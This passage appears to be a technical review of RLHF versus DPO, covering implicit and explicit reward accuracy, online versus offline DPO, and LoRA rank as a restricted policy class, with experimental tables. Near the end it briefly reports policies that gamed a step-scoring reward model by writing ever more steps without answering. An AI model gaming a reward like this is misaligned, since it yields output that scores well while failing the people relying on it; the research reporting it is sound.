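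Suppose we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The new policy's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. Rescaling can only lower the probabilities, so the new policy gives a correct response at most e^(δ/β) times as often as the reference does. With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference succeeds once in 10 billion attempts, the new policy succeeds only about twice in a million.

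Razin and colleagues tested this in a neural network using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. Each prompt described a graph, and the two responses listed its vertices in different orders, only one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B.

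| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test data | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly more accurate even though it never generated a correct cycle for any graph. A network could do this by following the reference policy until only one vertex remains, checking whether the completed list would form a cycle, and halving the probability of the last vertex if it would not. Among lists of all the vertices, each one that does not form a cycle would then have an implicit reward β log 2 lower than any that does, but the policy would be no better than the reference at finding cycles.

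This qualifies the earlier argument that an implicit reward is harder to represent than an explicit one. A network must compute the soft value after every partial response to represent π* exactly, but it can rank two finished responses by evaluating them only at the end, as an explicit reward model does.

The experiment does not refute the claim that RLHF finds better policies because judging is simpler than generating. The DPO-trained model judged almost perfectly but generated nothing useful, which is a severe case of the failure that Swamy and colleagues describe. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may explain why DPO's policies are worse, but deny that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate.

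### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy to the way the two models learn. In the simplest case, each response is a single token and the network's internal representations stay fixed, so an implicit reward model trains only the output layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. Training on a comparison between two tokens changes only their two rows. The log-probabilities of all other tokens shift by the same amount so that the probabilities still sum to one. The model therefore learns nothing about how to rank tokens missing from the training data, and its accuracy on them remains 50%.

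An explicit reward model instead learns one set of weights for the representation of the whole response. If "certainly" has a similar representation to "yes", then a preference for "yes" over "no" also raises the score of "certainly". Both models can fit the training data perfectly in this theorem, so the difference comes from which of the possible fits gradient descent finds, not from misspecification.

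With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one wording may lower the probability of others, including some with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained four language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were about 2% accurate, nearly always preferring disagreement.

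Larger tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on RewardMATH, a mathematical one. They then tested the reward models on similar data, on data with different wording, and on other subjects. For UltraFeedback, the reworded data were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

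| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

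On mathematics from another dataset, the explicit models kept their accuracy and the implicit ones fell almost to chance. The general preference data supports the explanation less clearly. Changing the wording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, though the explicit models stayed ahead. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out examples already differ from the training data mainly in wording, which would explain why the implicit models start so far behind.

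Razin and colleagues' explanation does not account for the 10-point lead of the implicit models on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback. They leave this question open and expect that other factors also matter. They ruled out two candidates. Training explicit models on the representations of every intermediate token did not remove the gap, and neither did removing the reference policy from the implicit reward.

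Explicit models also separated responses by wider margins relative to the overall spread of their scores. This could help the second stage of RLHF, since Razin's earlier theorem shows that policy optimisation is slow when a reward model scores the policy's responses nearly equally.

### What would decide between the explanations

Swamy and colleagues mainly address the quality of policies, and Razin and colleagues the accuracy of rankings, so their explanations overlap less than they seem to and could both be right. We don't yet know how much of RLHF's lead would remain if implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate.

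The existing tests leave this unclear. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that relies on particular words need not do badly on it, and the absence of an RLHF advantage there fits either explanation. The two-word summaries are more informative. The single-token theorem implies that explicit rewards should still have an advantage for words absent from the training data, however short the response. But generating a summary that short should be almost as easy as judging one, so RLHF's tiny gain on the task favours Swamy and colleagues' explanation. However, most of the useful words may have appeared in the training comparisons, and the experiment measured only the policies' win rates. Repeating it with some words held out, and also measuring the accuracy of both kinds of reward, would better distinguish the two explanations.

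Another test would be to add paraphrases of each response to the training comparisons. If dependence on wording is the problem, this should bring the implicit reward model's accuracy close to that of the explicit one. If RLHF still produced better policies than DPO, the remaining advantage would have to come from policy optimisation or the policy class.

The second stage of RLHF could also use DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues tried something similar when they used the implicit reward to choose among summaries from the DPO policy. The chosen summaries were better than the policy's usual ones, so the implicit reward could still improve the policy's output. Choosing with a separate reward model gave even better summaries. Both the search for a good policy and the accuracy of the reward seem to matter on this task.

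Experiments with more data could distinguish both explanations from a misspecified policy class. With enough comparisons, the wording would be familiar and the policy could be learned without a simple reward to guide it, so RLHF's lead should shrink under either explanation. If the lead levelled off above zero, that would point to the policy class. To measure how far each method falls short of the best policy in the class, experimenters would need a task with few enough responses to list, a known reward and a small network. They could then search for the highest regularised value the network can reach and compare it with the value each method achieves.

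## Comparisons of RLHF and DPO in larger language models

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true reward or V_Π, so nobody can measure how far a method falls short. At best, a benchmark estimates the difference between two trained policies:

V(π_A) − V(π_B) = (V_Π − V(π_B)) − (V_Π − V(π_A))

The value of the best policy in the class, V_Π, cancels when one method's shortfall is subtracted from the other's, so comparing two methods doesn't show how close either comes to that policy. If one method leads by five points, it may have found the best policy in the class, or both may be far below it. Most benchmarks don't measure even this difference in value, because they report accuracy or win rates without a penalty for distance from the reference policy.

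### Bounds on the oracle value

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, experimenters know the reward. The best known run then gives a lower bound on V_Π, because no policy in the class is worth more than V_Π. A method that does worse in the same class falls short of V_Π by at least the difference between its score and the best run's. The best run doesn't show how much higher V_Π is, and if experimenters picked it from many noisy runs, its score is probably a little higher than its true value.

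A best-of-n sample consists of n responses from the reference policy, of which one keeps the response with the highest reward. This makes a response at quantile u of the reference policy's rewards n u^(n−1) times as likely, so the divergence from the reference is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

if no responses tie, and at most this if some do. Subtracting β times the divergence from the average reward gives the value of best-of-n as a policy. This is a lower bound on V*, the maximum over all policies. It doesn't bound V_Π in either direction, because the network may be unable to produce such good responses in a single attempt.

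*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough example. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 32.4% of problems from the 2024 AIME math competition on average, but at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 76.7% of them. The divergence for n = 32 is at most 2.50, so at β = 0.1 best-of-32 has a value of at least 0.767 − 0.1 × 2.50 = 0.517. The unrestricted optimum V* is therefore also at least 0.517. Reinforcement learning on the whole network raised the average to only 34.9%, which is at least 0.168 below V* at that β. The figures don't show how much of this shortfall is the approximation gap. Some of it also arises because the model trained on other problems and the test has only 30.

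### DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning with the same reward

In comparisons of the two methods, RLHF usually has a reward model and fresh samples, while DPO has neither. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors by using the same source of reward for every method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to chat prompts. For DPO, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, or the highest-scoring chat response with the lowest.

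They also varied how often DPO received new responses from the current policy. The chat scores below are from AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Updates between new samples | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No new samples | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
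| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval, with the same loss and network. GRPO and online DPO had much closer scores, and neither led on every test. In mathematics, drawing new samples every 100 updates was enough to get the full gain.

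A separate reward model therefore can't be the whole reason RLHF tends to beat ordinary DPO. Offline DPO used the same source of labels here and still did worse. Fresh samples may have helped by improving coverage or, in a restricted class, by changing which pairs DPO fits best. The higher-scoring response also always won in these pairs, so the offline loss had no minimum at π*. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

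The online runs also used more computation because they generated responses throughout training. Some DPO runs updated the reference policy during training, so the penalty didn't measure distance from the original model. Length bias may also have inflated the chat scores, though not the mathematics scores. Athene-RM-8B tended to give longer answers higher rewards, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model by a length-adjusted reward, which may not have removed the bias entirely.

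Which policy is better also depends on the prompts and reward used to judge them. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0 while nearly doubling the AlpacaEval score. Training on both chat and math prompts gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

A smaller test, in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), favoured DPO. A language model wrote plans for another agent, which succeeded 21% of the time when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% when it was trained with GRPO. The paper attributes this to rewards varying greatly in size between instructions, which affects DPO less because it only ranks plans for the same instruction. The difference is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

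### Reward quality and competing explanations

According to the theorems for unlimited data, RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy class is misspecified and worse when only the reward class is. Shi and colleagues find support for both predictions in earlier studies. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama models, using safety data and programming problems from APPS, and found that RLHF did better when it had a perfect reward signal. Ivison and colleagues found in the same year that RLHF could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models if the reward model was good.

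These results are in the predicted direction but don't test the mechanism. Xu and colleagues found that PPO won consistently with large batches, normalised advantages and a gradually updated reference model. They also found that DPO could favour responses outside its data, and that repeating DPO with new samples might work better. RLHF could therefore have done better because of tuning and data coverage, even if the policy class contained π*.

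Shi and colleagues argue that DPO does better when the reward model is weak, and cite the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, in which PPO's reward model was trained for only three epochs. But DPO also beat PPO in that experiment when PPO used the true reward, so a weak reward model can't fully explain the result.

### Low-rank adapters as a restricted policy class

Developers often restrict the policy class deliberately, to save memory. The most common way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

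W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. The rank r sets the size of the class. At rank 1, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model.

If the adapters cover the same matrices, these classes are nested. A rank-64 adapter can reproduce any rank-1 adapter, full fine-tuning (training every weight) can reproduce both, and setting B to zero gives back the original model. V_Π therefore can't fall as the rank rises. When a policy trained at a higher rank scores worse than one trained at a lower rank, it falls short of the best policy in its class by at least the difference, apart from noise in the scores.

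That bound can be very large. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. The rank-128 class contains the rank-1 policy that scored 79.3%, so the rank-128 run fell at least 74.6 points short of the best policy in its class. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% in the same setting and averaged 73.2% over three seeds.

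Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, searched for the best rate in each setting and found no such collapse. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, and training went almost identically across ranks on a harder set with Qwen3-8B. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

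This difference in learning rates may explain a contrary result. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 44.9% for full fine-tuning, 42.5% for LoRA at rank 32 and 40.5% at rank 1, the same as before training. They conclude that reinforcement learning requires a minimum level of expressiveness. But they used one learning rate for all these runs, and in additional tests of LoRA they tried only lower rates. A limit on expressiveness also can't explain why rank 16 scored higher than rank 32, at 43.9%.

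Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning needs little capacity because each response provides only about one bit of information, whether it was correct. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. The same should hold for preference data, since a choice between two responses also carries at most one bit. The argument shows that an adapter could store the information training provides, but not that the adapter's policy class contains a good policy.

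*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a 2026 student project by Gernitis, tested whether denser rewards require higher LoRA ranks. On Qwen3-1.7B, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning both when the reward was a single judgment of the answer (55.0% against 55.3%) and when a larger model scored every token (42.7% against 42.0%). Each run lasted only 100 steps, and the test had 100 problems, so the experiment could have missed small effects of rank.

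Training also leaves much of the available rank unused. Kazakov and Javat estimate that the update at rank 256 was spread over only about 18 effective directions. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this effective rank falls steadily during reinforcement learning. Models with equal scores may still have different policies. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

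### Very small adapters and model size

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, restricted the class much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the largest singular values of W, the matrices P are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v. Layers can share these numbers, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

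| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 to 16 | 37.1 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 to 252 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 to 504 | 46.1 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| About 100,000 to 130,000 | 46.9 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B instruction-tuned model about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to get within 5% of the full fine-tuning result. The mathematics model needed many more than the instruction-tuned model of the same size, so what a model has already learned matters too. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training mainly changes its style, for example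 by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and took the full fine-tuning results from an earlier study.

These scores are lower bounds on what each class can achieve. The small differences between the larger classes show that training gained little from the extra parameters, but the approximation gap could still be large, with both classes far below V*.

The choice of training method mattered most in the smallest classes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7B instruction-tuned model started at 76%. Training 13 parameters raised its score to 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training on example solutions. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95% and 84%. Both classes contained a better policy than the one supervised training found. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training uses its few parameters to reproduce irrelevant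 details of the examples. They didn't test DPO, but it might have a similar problem because its loss also measures fit to given data rather than reward.

Small classes have an advantage when data are limited. An adapter of b bits allows at most 2^b policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability no policy's average reward on n training prompts exceeds its true average by more than

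√((b log 2 + log 20)/(2n))

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 208 bits, and GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the limit is about 0.10. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, the limit is about 47, which is too large to be useful. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA and a related argument to get informative guarantees.

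### Adapters with learned rewards and preference data

Most of these experiments based the reward on automatic checks of the answer. With learned rewards, the effect of rank is less clear. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), language models graded responses against lists of criteria. Full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 under three versions of this reward, while LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.295 under all three. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity limited its score. Undertraining seems at least as likely, because it would produce the same pattern and much smaller adapters do well in mathematics.

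Earlier work on RLHF also gave mixed results. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that LoRA rank made little difference to reward models, but that higher ranks improved policies. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), PPO with LoRA won 47.5% of comparisons against a baseline model, slightly more than the 46.7% that an existing fully fine-tuned model won with the same KL penalty.

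A bad reward can matter far more than the size of the policy class. Gernitis also trained with a reward model that scored each step of a solution without access to the correct answer. Accuracy first rose to between 46% and 51%, then fell to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning, because the policies learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer.

Rank seems to matter little for DPO within the usual range. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports GSM8K scores of 63.5, 64.4 and 63.8 for DPO on Llama-3-8B at ranks 4, 16 and 64. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found roughly the same DPO results at ranks 16 and 64 on four models.

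DPO could still have a large shortfall at all these ranks, because a class can have a high oracle value without containing π*, as in the symmetric example with rewards 1, 1 and 0. The closest evidence from language models is that AuxDPO had higher ranking accuracy than DPO with a small last-layer adapter, but that test did not measure how much reward DPO lost.
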